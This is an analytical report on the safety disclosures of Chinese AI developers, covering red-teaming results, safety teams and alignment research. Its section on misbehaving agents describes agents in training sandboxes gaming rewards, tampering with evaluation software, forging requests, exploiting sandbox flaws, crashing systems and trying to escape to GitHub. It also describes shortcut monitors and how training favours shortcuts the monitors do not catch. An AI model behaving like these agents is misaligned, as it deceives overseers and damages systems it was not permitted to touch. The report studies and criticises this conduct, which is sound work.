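The published R1 tests came too late to influence the release of the weights. DeepSeek took four of the six public benchmark results from HELM, an independent evaluation platform, in April 2025, three months after R1 came out. The in-house comparison includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, a month after R1. DeepSeek may well have run earlier tests, but it published no results that bore on the decision to release. In response to the findings, it advised developers who offer R1 to the public to build a similar filter.

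The tests also cover a narrower range of hazards than the 28 categories might suggest. They measure whether R1 gives a harmful answer, but not whether that answer would help a criminal. The safety report contains no dangerous-capability evaluation and no test of R1 as an agent.

Political speech isn't among the four groups of harm either, though it comes first in the question banks that China's regulator requires. DeepSeek must have done some testing on it for its Chinese service. The *Nature* paper therefore can't be a full account of the company's safety work, and it shows readers abroad the part that most resembles Western practice.

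### V4 and V4.1

DeepSeek did not include a comparable report with its next major release. The technical report for that release, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has long chapters on training and evaluation, but they contain no safety tests or red-teaming results.

DeepSeek had many people available to evaluate V4-Pro, but it does not report how often jailbreaks get past the model's safety training. Human graders compared V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 office tasks, without knowing which model had produced which document. They marked layout among other things, and the results show that V4-Pro's slides still need work. The company also asked 85 of its own developers and researchers whether V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model, and 52% said yes.

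R1's safety report appeared eight months after the model was released. A report for V4 could still follow, though V4 has now been out for nearly eight months.

V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, has a technical report with a little more on security. DeepSeek published the weights with it. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the evaluation chapter includes three cybersecurity benchmarks:

| Benchmark | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
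|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 76.7% | 88.1% | 84.5% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 30.9% | 62.8% | 74.3% |
| ExploitGym | 1.8% | 15.3% | 33.7% |

DeepSeek presents these scores as a new record for open-source models. It addresses the risk in one sentence, calling the skills "dual-use" and encouraging people to apply them responsibly, for example in defensive research. The table also lists a CyberGym score of 84.5% for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, again as a measure of the model's ability.

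A risk assessment could start from the same numbers, but testers would also need to estimate how much more damage an attacker could do with the model than without it. The company would then need to decide what result would delay the release or require a safeguard. The ExploitGym score rose more than eightfold between V4-Flash and V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek doesn't give readers enough information to tell whether that increase is harmless, as it might be if the solved tasks are very different from real attacks, or whether it matters a great deal.

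DeepSeek's scores measure a skill, whereas Moonshot's comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro used a cyber benchmark to measure a safeguard.

DeepSeek's scores may not be fully reliable even as measures of skill, because DeepSeek saw the model looking for loopholes during CyberGym despite the company's precautions.

The missing filter results matter more for V4.1-Flash than they would for a closed model. At launch, DeepSeek (2026) promised to work with the open-source community on running the model, and invited anyone planning a deployment with 2,000 GPUs to get in touch. An operator of that size could serve many people. The R1 report advises operators to add their own filter, but the V4.1-Flash evaluation has no figures to help them judge how much filtering the model needs.

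DeepSeek followed with an update, V4.1-Flash-1017, on 17 October, advertising "stronger benchmark performance, faster task completion, and shorter outputs" (The Straits Times, *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*). Safety figures for the update came from Fangcun AI, an outside group in Beijing that had no funding or special access from DeepSeek (The Straits Times, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*).

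### DeepSeek's statement that it red-teams

DeepSeek says publicly that it red-teams its models. In *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, a document for users, it says it works to improve safety "throughout the entire lifecycle of model development, training, and deployment", with measures that include internal risk management systems, safety assessments and "red team testing".

In the statement, DeepSeek answers only one of the six questions, the one about stage, by claiming to test at every stage. It doesn't name any model it tested, say how many testers it used or whether they were independent, or report any results. It also doesn't mention changing or delaying a release because of a result.

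The document is more specific about training. DeepSeek filters hate speech, pornography, violence and spam out of the raw data, uses software and people to look for bias, and later trains the model on "specialized safety data" to align it with human values. To judge whether these measures work, readers would need figures like R1's unsafe rates, measured before and after the training.

The hazards DeepSeek lists are widely recognised concerns about misuse: privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination. It doesn't mention cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it doesn't connect any of the listed hazards to its red-teaming. DeepSeek may have done more than the statement describes, since it has reportedly run unpublished tests for self-replication and cyberattack skills.

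Mint repeated the claim in a September 2026 article on Chinese companies' guardrails. It added that DeepSeek recommends limiting agents' permissions, isolating complex tasks, and requiring human approval for significant operations. This is good advice, but it moves part of the safety work from the developer to the user. DeepSeek's own statement is still the only evidence for the red-teaming claim, since the news reports only repeat it.

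### Z.ai's reports and its survey answers

Z.ai and Tsinghua University published the technical report on GLM-5, Z.ai's flagship model at the time, in February 2026. The eight benchmarks at the front of *GLM-5* (2026) measure reasoning, coding and work as an agent, and none of them tests safety.

The report also shows how loosely developers use the word "alignment". Its abstract presents a new reinforcement learning system as a way to "advance model alignment and autonomy". In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. The new system generates attempts and trains on them separately so that chips don't sit idle. Faster training may make GLM-5 better at following instructions, but it isn't evidence that GLM-5 refuses dangerous requests or stays within its permissions. A reader who searched Chinese technical reports for "alignment" would therefore overestimate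 how much safety research they contain.

Z.ai gave safety as a reason to hold back the weights of its newer model, GLM-5.4, but did not publish the tests it wanted to complete first.

Z.ai has been more forthcoming when asked directly. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, surveys developers for its regular comparison of their safety practices. The survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) had 34 questions, including six on outside testing before release and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Three of the nine companies in the index are Chinese. Z.ai answered the survey, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not.

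According to the index, which used public documents as well as the answers, Z.ai still has no published safety framework, more than two years after it promised one in Seoul. A company can have internal rules without publishing a framework, but then outsiders can't check whether it followed them or changed them when a model failed.

The institute does credit Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure" and with measures against threats from models used inside the company. Incident response is useful, but it starts after something has gone wrong, whereas red-teaming tries to find faults beforehand. It is also less useful for open weights, because Z.ai can't fix copies others have downloaded.

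Outsiders can't verify what Z.ai tells the survey about its internal procedures, so its answers count as "testing asserted" in the terms used earlier. The company also has an obvious interest in a good rating. The answers are still useful because they are specific enough for a later leak, incident or audit to contradict. DeepSeek's general statement would be much harder to contradict.

The index's reviewers also criticise Z.ai for "complete passivity" in leaving its strategy on the most extreme risks to the government. The criticism is persuasive because the tests the government requires largely omit those risks. The institute criticises Alibaba and DeepSeek for the same thing, so the criticism didn't arise because Z.ai answered the survey.

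### Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance and Tencent

According to the Future of Life Institute, Alibaba's Qwen team works on the safety of the model itself, and the company's security team provides a second layer. The R1 results show why it matters which layer a company tests. Both layers can protect users of Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba keeps on its own servers. People who download a smaller Qwen model get only the safeguards the Qwen team built into it, so they need test results for the model alone.

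The institute also notes that Alibaba discloses more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against the intentions of their users or developers. This tendency is separate from giving harmful answers, and DeepSeek's R1 report doesn't cover it.

Alibaba has named the hazards it addressed in training Qwen4-Max, but this does not show how the model performs in tests. The principles that Mint attributes to Alibaba, such as reliability, privacy protection and human oversight, are less specific and would fit almost any model from any company. One of the clearest public figures on an Alibaba model's resistance to jailbreaks, the 29.7% for Qwen2.5, comes from its competitor DeepSeek.

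Moonshot's comparison for K3.1 Pro answers the six questions better than most of this material does. Moonshot named the hazard and the model, published the comparison before releasing the weights, and gave scores with and without the safeguard. But it did not specify a score at which it would have withheld the weights.

The comparison also covers only hacking. In September, Mint reported that Moonshot was reviewing its Kimi agents after researchers had used them to get information on carrying out assassinations and producing biological weapons. A better result on hacking the following month did not show that Moonshot had fixed that problem. To show that, Moonshot would need to publish the review's findings, the changes it made, and the results of the same attacks on the corrected model.

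The most useful safety disclosure for an open-weight model is a result for the exact version people will download, produced while the developer can still delay the release. MiniMax's planned safety reviews of M4 could provide this, but the company would have to publish the scores and name the outside reviewer.

Tencent has a safety framework that covers data, algorithms and operations, according to Mint. A framework that broad describes how a company organises its work, so readers can't infer from it how any one model performs. Tencent has also promised to publish system cards for Hy4, which would be more useful because they concern a specific model. The cards would need to give failure rates and describe the attacks to be as informative as the R1 report, and would also need to cover agents and dangerous capabilities to be more informative.

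ByteDance has not released the weights of Seed 2.1, so outsiders can test the finished service, with whatever filters ByteDance has put around it, but not the model alone. Only ByteDance can run the comparison that exposed R1's weakness on Seed 2.1. The institute's index doesn't cover ByteDance, Moonshot, MiniMax or Tencent, so there are no survey answers from them.

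## What developers report about misbehaving agents

Chinese developers say little about misbehaviour in their safety statements, but several describe it in engineering reports. During reinforcement learning, agents attempt thousands of tasks inside sandboxes, which are computer environments sealed off from other systems, and they sometimes earn the reward in ways the developer did not intend. Reports from 2026 describe such cases in chapters on training and infrastructure rather than in safety chapters. These cases are some of the best evidence of what the models do when they have tools and a goal.

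The best-known example of reward hacking comes from 2016, when OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and used the game's points to measure how well it raced. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets over and over. It scored more than human players without ever finishing the race. Colville, now an analyst at the think tank ASPI, retells the story in a newsletter issue about what Chinese labs admit in their technical papers.

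Coding agents have a similar opportunity. A typical training task is to fix a bug in a public software project, and the agent earns a reward if the program then passes a set of tests. The project's programmers usually fixed the bug long ago, so the fix is online. An agent that copies it passes the tests without working out the repair itself, and the reward makes it more likely to copy next time. The developer then pays for training that raises the model's score without making it more useful. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to study this behaviour, whatever they think about safety.

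### What cheating costs a developer

In *The Verification Horizon*, a June 2026 paper on how to reward coding agents, Alibaba's Qwen team argues that no automatic check captures exactly what a user wants. Tests are easy to run but cover only a small part of what the user wants. A language model acting as judge covers more, but a stronger model can learn to fool it. Human experts are too slow to grade training at scale. The team concludes that reward hacking is "not a bug that can be patched" and that developers must keep rebuilding their checks as models improve.

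The researchers studied a version of Alibaba's Qwen-Turbo model on bug fixes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They had already deleted the later history of each project, which could reveal the fix, and cut off the network for tasks that did not need it. The model still searched the project's history in 21% of attempts and tampered with the evaluation software in 8%. These shortcuts no longer helped, as attempts that used them passed the tests less often than the average of 60%. The model retrieved a finished solution in only 4% of attempts, but 72% of those passed.

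The team then added a monitor to the training. It checks the record of each attempt against a list of known shortcuts and lowers the reward when it finds one. Between rounds, a reviewing agent looks for new shortcuts to add to the list. These are the average results on three coding benchmarks:

| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the monitor | 37.8% | 1.3% |
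| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests without triggering it | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The last row shows the total score, which is what developers normally publish. The monitored model's total is almost eight points lower, even though it solved one and a half times as many problems without a detected shortcut. A company that compared only the totals would therefore choose the model that cheats.

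The same monitor set the penalty and measured the improvement. A shortcut that isn't on the monitor's list counts as an honest success, so the training favours unlisted shortcuts over those the monitor catches. Updating the list reduces this problem, but a second monitor not used in training would have measured the improvement more reliably. The figures are for Qwen-Turbo, so they don't show how often Qwen4-Max takes shortcuts.

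### DeepSeek's agents

DeepSeek has published the most detailed account of misbehaving agents. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the platform that runs the company's sandboxes. A single unit of the platform runs about 3 million sandboxes a day, and DeepSeek has used the platform to train and evaluate its models from V3.2 to V4.1.

Inside the sandboxes, agents searched the platform's own files and logs for leftover answers. They tried to forge user requests and overwrite a basic system program to get around checks. (Colville describes the forgeries as official system instructions, but DeepSeek's engineers write of user requests.) After the engineers restricted access to the files, one agent corrupted the disk's file system while trying to get around the restriction, which forced the file system to shut down.

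Other agents looked for outside answers by scanning for servers they could reach and using software download services to fetch existing solutions, including code hosted on GitHub. The engineers concluded that checking an agent's final output isn't a reliable way to tell whether it solved the task as intended.

Some of the damage was accidental. One agent ran an ordinary search across an entire system and crashed the kernel, the core of the operating system. Another, in a hacking exercise, ran its attack commands in its own environment instead of on the target machine. A third started a command that never stopped printing, and the platform saved tens of gigabytes of output. An agent can make mistakes like these without any tendency to cheat, and one with broad permissions could make them on a customer's computer too.

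*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that agents "frequently" attempted reward hacking or accidentally crashed their environment. Some exploited recently disclosed software vulnerabilities, and some deleted critical files. DeepSeek now counts a crash as a failed attempt and has tightened the rules on which files and network addresses an agent can reach. It acknowledges that these restrictions solve "only part of the problem" and are not a general defence against destructive behaviour.

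The main omission is numbers. "Frequently" could mean one sandbox in ten or one in ten thousand, and at 3 million sandboxes a day even the lower rate would produce 300 cases daily. DeepSeek doesn't report whether the behaviour became rarer after the new controls, or how often the released version of V4.1-Flash behaves this way. The new controls protect DeepSeek's servers but don't come with the downloadable weights, and neither does the filter that made R1 look safe.

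Colville writes that no Chinese lab has disclosed an agent breaking through a properly secured sandbox or causing a security incident in someone else's systems. DeepSeek's remark about vulnerabilities is nearly an exception to the first claim, because some of the flaws were in software that enforces the sandbox's restrictions, but DeepSeek doesn't make clear how far the agents got. Colville's statement holds, but it depends heavily on the word "properly", since a sandbox with a known flaw arguably isn't properly secured.

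### Xiaomi's figures

Xiaomi, the phone and car maker, isn't one of the seven main developers, but its October report on its models, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), includes a figure of the kind DeepSeek left out. In early experiments, Xiaomi saw its agents fetching published fixes over the network. One agent, tasked with stopping the charting program Matplotlib from restoring labels that a user had hidden, downloaded the latest version of Matplotlib to look at the repaired code.

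In response, Xiaomi rewrote some of the bad attempts so that the model identifies and corrects its faulty reasoning, then trained the model on them. Xiaomi writes that this improved the model's alignment but gives no measurement. It also removed leftover answers from the sandboxes and blocked their network access to published fixes.

Next, Xiaomi set a "hack agent" to attack the sandboxes, starting from tricks the engineers already knew. It found many ways to cheat that they had not seen. The engineers closed these and reran the agent until it could no longer find a way to cheat in any sandbox. Xiaomi calls this adversarial screening. It is effectively automated red-teaming of the training environment rather than the finished model.

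During the main training run, grading software checked for remaining cases and cancelled the reward when it confirmed one. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts. Each training step had about 25,000 attempts, so a rate just under 2% would mean almost 500 confirmed hacks per step. The true number may be higher, because the software cancelled a reward only when it found evidence that the agent had relied on a leaked or outside answer.

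Xiaomi's earlier *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (January 2026) described how models could look ahead in a project's history to find the fix. The company said it had changed its training environments and "repeatedly" confirmed that its model showed no reward hacking at all. The October report covers a newer model and lists five other kinds of shortcut, all involving newer versions or outside information. The January statement may well have been true of the trick Xiaomi was checking for, but a claim of "no reward hacking", like "safety tested", means little unless the company names what it looked for.

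Xiaomi reports no crashes caused by agents. It attributes the interruptions in its training runs to faults such as memory errors, a cluster failure and a lost network connection. It does not say how MiMo-V2.6 behaves on a user's computer, where nobody has blocked the network or removed the answers.

### Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax

The other developers have disclosed less, according to Colville's survey of their papers and blog posts. Z.ai reported that its agents used their sandboxes' network access to look for answers elsewhere, including on GitHub. Xiaomi and DeepSeek found similar behavior, and DeepSeek also gave details about forged requests and damaged systems.

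Moonshot acknowledged that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems in early testing, and explained that more capable agents "explore more aggressively". Colville criticizes Moonshot for describing the crashes without mentioning K3's tendency to leave the sandbox in search of answers. The evidence for that tendency comes from Frontier Security, a US start-up that tested K3 in August. Its sandbox was misconfigured and let the model reach a few websites, and K3 went straight to GitHub.

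Moonshot has been more open about its tools. On 27 July, Moonshot and the open-source group kvcache-ai published AgentENV, the software that runs sandboxes for training its agents, as reported in Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. Outsiders can examine how the software isolates an agent, but they can't learn from it what K3 did inside the sandbox.

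Colville considers MiniMax the most opaque of the group. In its posts about the M2 and M3 models, MiniMax openly discusses reward hacking in mathematical proofs and in training chatbots to be realistic, but it doesn't mention sandbox escapes. It may have seen none, seen some and not published them, or not looked. The lack of reports shouldn't count in MiniMax's favor, because a developer that never audits its agents has nothing to report and can look better than Xiaomi, which audited its agents and published what it found.

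### Alibaba's comparison of rival models

In late September Alibaba Token Hub, the business group that includes the Qwen team, published a study of how inclined models were to try to leave the sandbox to obtain answers. It compared Qwen3.8, then Alibaba's latest model, with models from Z.ai, OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined, and Qwen3.8 also made such attempts, according to Colville. The researchers did not measure whether any attempts succeeded.

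Alibaba's ranking counts attempts to leave the sandbox, so a model that ranks worse is not necessarily more dangerous to other people's systems. A model that tries to leave in 40 runs out of 100 and never gets out would rank worse than one that tries in five and gets out in three, but the second is more dangerous. Attempts are still worth counting because they depend less on how well the testers built the sandbox and may predict what a model will do in a weaker one.

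Alibaba also had a commercial interest in the result, which ranked its domestic competitor Z.ai last. Its admission about Qwen3.8 makes the study more credible, because a company that only wanted to embarrass Z.ai could have left that out.

An outside benchmark from August suggests that cheating is a problem across the industry, not just among Chinese models. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine-learning tasks with optional planted shortcuts. Reward-hacking rates ranged from 20.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and five of the seven agents were above 50%. Instructions that stressed valid solutions lowered the rate by only about six percentage points on average. Taking a planted shortcut is different from escaping a sandbox, so these rates can't confirm or refute Alibaba's ranking.

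### Would a serious incident become public?

All the misbehaviour that the companies have described took place in training or testing. Colville doubts that a Chinese lab would tell the public if its agents broke into another organisation's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

China's 2025 National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures (国家网络安全事件报告管理办法) require organisations to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. The Chinese government could therefore know about a serious incident that outside researchers never hear of. Colville notes that the United States also has no comprehensive federal requirement for public disclosure.

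Separate rules govern how companies and researchers disclose software vulnerabilities, flaws in code that hackers can exploit. These rules matter because AI agents have become good at finding them. Z.ai kept a public ledger of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had identified, and said it listed only those already public. It later removed the ledger from its website, which now directs readers to state vulnerability databases for future findings.

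Colville infers from the removal that the government can close disclosure channels even when a lab wants to be open. That is plausible, but Colville cites no order to Z.ai, and the company may have acted out of caution. Governments also have a good reason to control the timing of such announcements, because publicizing a flaw before it is repaired helps attackers. That reason is weaker here if, as Z.ai said, every entry was already public. The removal is also only indirect evidence about how Z.ai would handle an incident that its own model caused, because the ledger recorded flaws that the model found in other people's software.

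There are also broader reasons to expect little disclosure of incidents in China. Many Chinese labs withhold the details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policy, so their employees have no protected way to report problems. Public information about emergencies in the country has declined under Xi Jinping. In the OpenAI case, the affected company disclosed the break-in before OpenAI did, but victims in China might be less likely to go public because the rules there direct reports of serious incidents to the authorities.

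DeepSeek's reports are the best evidence against this pessimism. The company disclosed that its agents had forged requests, exploited vulnerabilities and shut down a file system, although no rule that Colville cites required it to. The reports are detailed enough for competitors to learn from.

DeepSeek was describing engineering problems on its own machines, in a report about the platform it built partly to contain them. The incidents help to explain why the platform needs its controls, and publishing them did the company little harm. An attack on an outside organisation would bring legal liability, angry customers and probably the government's attention. The report therefore shows that a Chinese lab can be frank about misbehaviour in training, but it is weak evidence about what the lab would do after harming someone else.

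Whether an incident became public would depend heavily on where the victim was. Several of the agents described here were looking for answers on GitHub, which, like Hugging Face, is an American service. A foreign company that traced an intrusion to a Chinese lab's agent could announce it without Chinese government approval. Incidents are most likely to stay hidden when both the lab and the victim are in China.

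## Alignment teams and their research

The engineers who run DeepSeek's training sandboxes reported that its agents forged requests and crashed machines, but their main concern was protecting the platform. A safety team looks for such behaviour deliberately and changes the model when it finds it. Chinese developers publish little about who does this work. ByteDance and Z.ai have given the most detail about their staff. For DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, outsiders don't even know the name or size of a safety team.

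### ByteDance's new department

In an internal email in October 2026, ByteDance's model research team, Seed, announced a new department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Yan Lin leads it and reports directly to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*. Seed is moving its Responsible AI team and part of the team that works on chat models into the department.

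ByteDance's department is supposed to make agents safer and guard against the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks of advanced models. It will write rules for how models should behave, build safety tests, do alignment training, and set up protective systems and monitoring. ByteDance is assigning people to catastrophic risks even though the filing tests required by China's regulator still largely omit them.

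ByteDance confirmed the team's existence on its recruitment site, where it invites "10 top researchers worldwide" to join. The jobs are mainly in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. In a recruitment post quoted in IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*, the company calls ten an initial number and lists the research areas. These include automated searches for vulnerabilities, tools for monitoring and explaining a model's behaviour, and test environments for agents. ByteDance also plans to seek independent testing and work with universities.

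The reports don't give the number of people transferring, so the department's total size is unknown, and it is unclear whether ten recruits would be a large or small addition.

The News International also reports that ByteDance promised computing capacity and research resources comparable to those of the teams that build frontier models. This kind of research needs a lot of compute, because comparing two methods of safety training requires training a model at least twice, and an automated red team may run an agent thousands of times. But "comparable" could refer to the department's total or to each researcher's share, and there is no figure for either. In the passage that IT Masters Mag quotes, ByteDance makes a vaguer promise of "resources and support" in keeping with frontier research.

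Yan works inside Seed, and researchers who work beside the people training a model can test it early and get the training changed. A compliance department elsewhere in the company might not see the model until it is nearly finished, when the easiest remedy is a filter. But Yan's findings go first to Wu, who also has to deliver competitive models and so has a strong reason not to delay a release. The reports on the email don't mention Yan having any power to block a launch.

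ByteDance reportedly created another department concerned with "safety" in August 2026. TechNode described it as a top-level department for AI data and safety, on the same level as Seed. Its head is Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive who oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming. The department grew out of a data team from 2023, and it reportedly finds, generates, cleans and grades training data for ByteDance's models. This work isn't red-teaming or alignment research, although good data helps with alignment. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so "safety" here may partly mean data security.

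### Was ByteDance the first?

The Paper, a state-backed newspaper, reported that Seed was the first frontier AI lab in China to set up a separate safety and alignment department. IT Home repeated this as fact, and Reuters attributed it to The Paper. UDN's *字節跳動成立AI安全部門 防AI代理失控* hedges the claim with "據了解" ("it is understood") and names no source. These reports seem to share a single source, so the repetition adds little evidence for the claim.

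The Paper argued that Chinese model teams had mostly left safety and alignment to the company-wide compliance system. This is plausible because companies have to deal with the internet regulator constantly, and a compliance department is the natural place for people who prepare filings and maintain question banks.

Z.ai, however, had a dedicated team months earlier. In survey answers that the Future of Life Institute published in July, the company listed a "Safety Center" with "10+" technical staff. The survey asked companies to list each team separately and to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research, such as studying how a model works internally. Z.ai listed only the Safety Center and described its work as immediate product safety. The centre works on jailbreak prevention, safety classifiers (software that flags harmful messages) and an "online safety controller".

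The classifiers and the controller presumably protect only Z.ai's own service, like DeepSeek's filter for R1. Jailbreak prevention can extend beyond that service, because a developer can train a model to resist attacks and that training stays in the weights.

"10+" could mean 11 people or 50, and 11 would have a lot of work. Z.ai also told the institute that it keeps records of all internal use of its models for at least 30 days and checks them for abnormal activity, including unexpected attempts by a model to act in the real world. It said it monitors suspicious outputs live and edits them automatically. Software can do much of this, but someone has to investigate the alerts. In its answer about the Safety Center, Z.ai didn't make clear whether the same staff do that, or to whom they report.

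Alibaba's two layers also complicate the claim, because the Qwen team does some of the safety work inside the lab. It is unclear how many safety staff the Qwen team and the company's security team each have, or who leads them. The Qwen team might have a permanent group of safety researchers, or its ordinary engineers might do the safety training alongside their other work.

ByteDance had people working on alignment before it created the new department. In an older staff profile, it describes a researcher on its language-model team as working on "super alignment", which usually means aligning AI systems that are more capable than the people checking them. The department therefore gives existing work a head, a budget and a name, which resembles the names of teams at OpenAI and Meta.

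ByteDance may well have been the first Chinese company to combine alignment research and catastrophic risks in one department of its model lab, though it was not the first Chinese developer with a dedicated safety team. Whether it was the first to do so depends on what counts as a frontier lab, because the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the InternLM models and has its own Safety and Trustworthy AI programme, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*.

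### DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

DeepSeek has pledged to have safety teams and tells users that it does red-team testing, but it doesn't describe the people who do it. Someone at DeepSeek must have written the 1,120 questions for the R1 report and run the attacks. It is unknown whether those people form a permanent team or whether they worked on V4.

Moonshot must have had staff to filter the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro and compare the two versions. These staff could equally have been safety specialists or members of the data team. It is also unclear whether safety specialists carried out MiniMax's internal reviews of M4.

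Colville toured several labs in spring 2026, including DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax, and wrote about the trip in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*. A developer who trained agents at one of the companies said the main challenge was stopping the agent from hacking websites. The developer's team had built its own safety framework and drawn on the work of METR, the US evaluation group.

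This is good evidence that engineers at a Chinese lab were working on agent safety before the government issued its policy on agents in May. Colville noted that technicians had already spent months on the problem. But the developer's company is anonymous, so outsiders can't ask to see the framework or match it to a model. Colville also didn't meet enough people to describe any lab's organisation. The group usually talked to only a few people at each company, and those people were trying to make a good impression.

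A company with no known safety team may still have people responsible for safety. In a small company, the engineers who train the model may also test it, and this can work well for faults that make the product worse. The risk is that nobody has the time to look for faults that customers wouldn't notice, or the standing to argue for a delay.

### What 1,604 job postings can show

Companies that don't describe their staff still have to advertise for them, so Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) used job descriptions to infer what DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba were doing. Their study for the research group Epoch AI, *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, uses a snapshot of the companies' careers sites from 23 June 2026.

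The method works best when a job posting names a specific skill. ByteDance advertised a job speeding up its models that involved working with Nvidia's CUDA software, which is strong evidence that it runs models on Nvidia chips. In another posting, it gave priority to candidates who knew Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend. That showed ByteDance was interested in Chinese chips, but not how many it had or how heavily it used them.

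The study reports no findings on safety roles. Its table of job areas has rows for coding, companion chatbots, robotics, science, cars, images and video, voice, and hardware, but none for safety or alignment. The companies may still have had safety vacancies. Ten such jobs would have made up only about 0.6% of the postings, and a study focused on other topics could easily omit them.

A search of the same data for terms such as "red team" or "alignment" would be useful, but the results could be ambiguous. Developers also use "alignment" for making a model better at following instructions, as Z.ai's report on GLM-5 shows. A job posting for a biosecurity tester would be much more informative, because it would show that the company intended to examine a particular hazard and expected the work to require staff time.

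Even a perfect search would find only the jobs a company was trying to fill on that day. A company may have many vacancies because its safety staff keep leaving, or none because its safety team is stable. Job listings also omit internal transfers. Seed could move the whole Responsible AI team into its new department without advertising a job, and its call for ten more researchers came almost four months after the snapshot.

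A team's job listings can also mislead, because other parts of the company may do related work. Wu and colleagues left ByteDance and Alibaba out of one comparison of sales jobs because Seed and Qwen may rely on their parent companies for sales. Similarly, someone who looked for safety jobs only among the Qwen team's vacancies would miss Alibaba's security team.

Some of the general findings help put ByteDance's recruitment in context. The six Chinese companies asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience, against 5.5 years at leading US labs, with postings that stated no requirement counted as zero in both averages. Among postings that gave a figure, the Chinese average was 3.4 years. Campus recruitment accounted for nearly 20% of the Chinese companies' open engineering roles. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company "hires on ability, not experience".

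ByteDance's worldwide search for top researchers therefore departs from the usual pattern. A company can teach a bright graduate to build a safety classifier, but it would struggle to set up a research programme on biological risks without someone who has done similar work. Such people are scarce in China, which may explain ByteDance's jobs in San Jose. MiniMax was also recruiting in California, with 16 openings in San Francisco in June.

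### Who publishes alignment research

The Chinese companies publish very little research on the most serious risks. The Future of Life Institute counted papers from the nine developers in its index, using a list that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman started and the institute extended to the end of May 2026. The list covers technical work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment, such as research on supervising models that are better than humans at a task and on removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Anthropic had the most papers, with 46. Alibaba had four, one from 2024, two from 2025 and one from 2026, and DeepSeek and Z.ai had none.

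The list omits model cards and research focused on making models more capable, which makes the Chinese total look smaller than it would under a broader definition. For example, DeepSeek's safety report on R1 was part of a paper about building the model. Many alignment researchers would classify its work on a filter as product safety rather than alignment anyway, because a filter doesn't change the model's own inclinations.

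Two papers from after the cut-off come closer to alignment research. Alibaba's June study of cheating by coding agents addresses a central alignment problem, how to reward a model for doing what people want. Xiaomi trained its model on corrected records of cheating to try to make it less inclined to cheat, whereas blocking network access only removes an opportunity to do so.

All three papers came from practical problems with a product or a training run. The companies have published much less about risks that have not yet caused such problems.

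Universities and state-backed institutes do far more. Concordia AI maintains a database of Chinese research on frontier AI safety. The database grew by a couple of papers a month in 2023 and by 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, according to *Nathan Goes to China*, the notes to a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode by Nathan Labenz, who visited China in July. Concordia AI published its annual report on the field in July, with an interactive website.

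ChinaTalk reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for roughly one in ten papers in the database. If that share still holds, the laboratory now produces five or six papers a month, more than the institute's entire count for Alibaba since 2024. The comparison is rough because the two lists use different criteria, but that alone can't explain such a large gap.

The growing number of papers shows that many people in China can now do alignment research, including some whom ByteDance might want to hire. It doesn't necessarily mean that models are getting safer, because researchers can repeat each other's work and a company may never use a method that worked in a university's experiment.

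### Why the research is in universities

ChinaTalk attributes the pattern largely to money. In the United States and Britain, wealthy donors pay for small independent groups that study AI risks. Chinese charities must by law work under Communist Party leadership, and their donors favour established causes such as health and education. Companies gave 77% of the about $21 billion in donations that charitable organisations in China received in 2023. Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap, because a 2016 law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner.

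Chinese graduates who worry about AI have few career options. ChinaTalk describes an underfunded PhD track and a handful of jobs. Ten well-paid positions at ByteDance could therefore make a real difference to the field, though they might draw researchers away from universities, where they would be freer to publish.

The biggest institutions are state-backed and do not work only on safety. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence both build models, and safety is only one part of CAICT's work. Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai laboratory, also chairs the TC260 working group on AI safety standards. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, is a network of people who already work at places like Tsinghua University and CAICT, so adding up the staff of these bodies would count some people more than once.

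Academics can experiment freely on open-weight models, but usually only after release, and they can't see all the data and rewards used to train them. An academic who finds that a model hides its intentions may be unable to tell which training stage caused it, and the company may have already released its next model.

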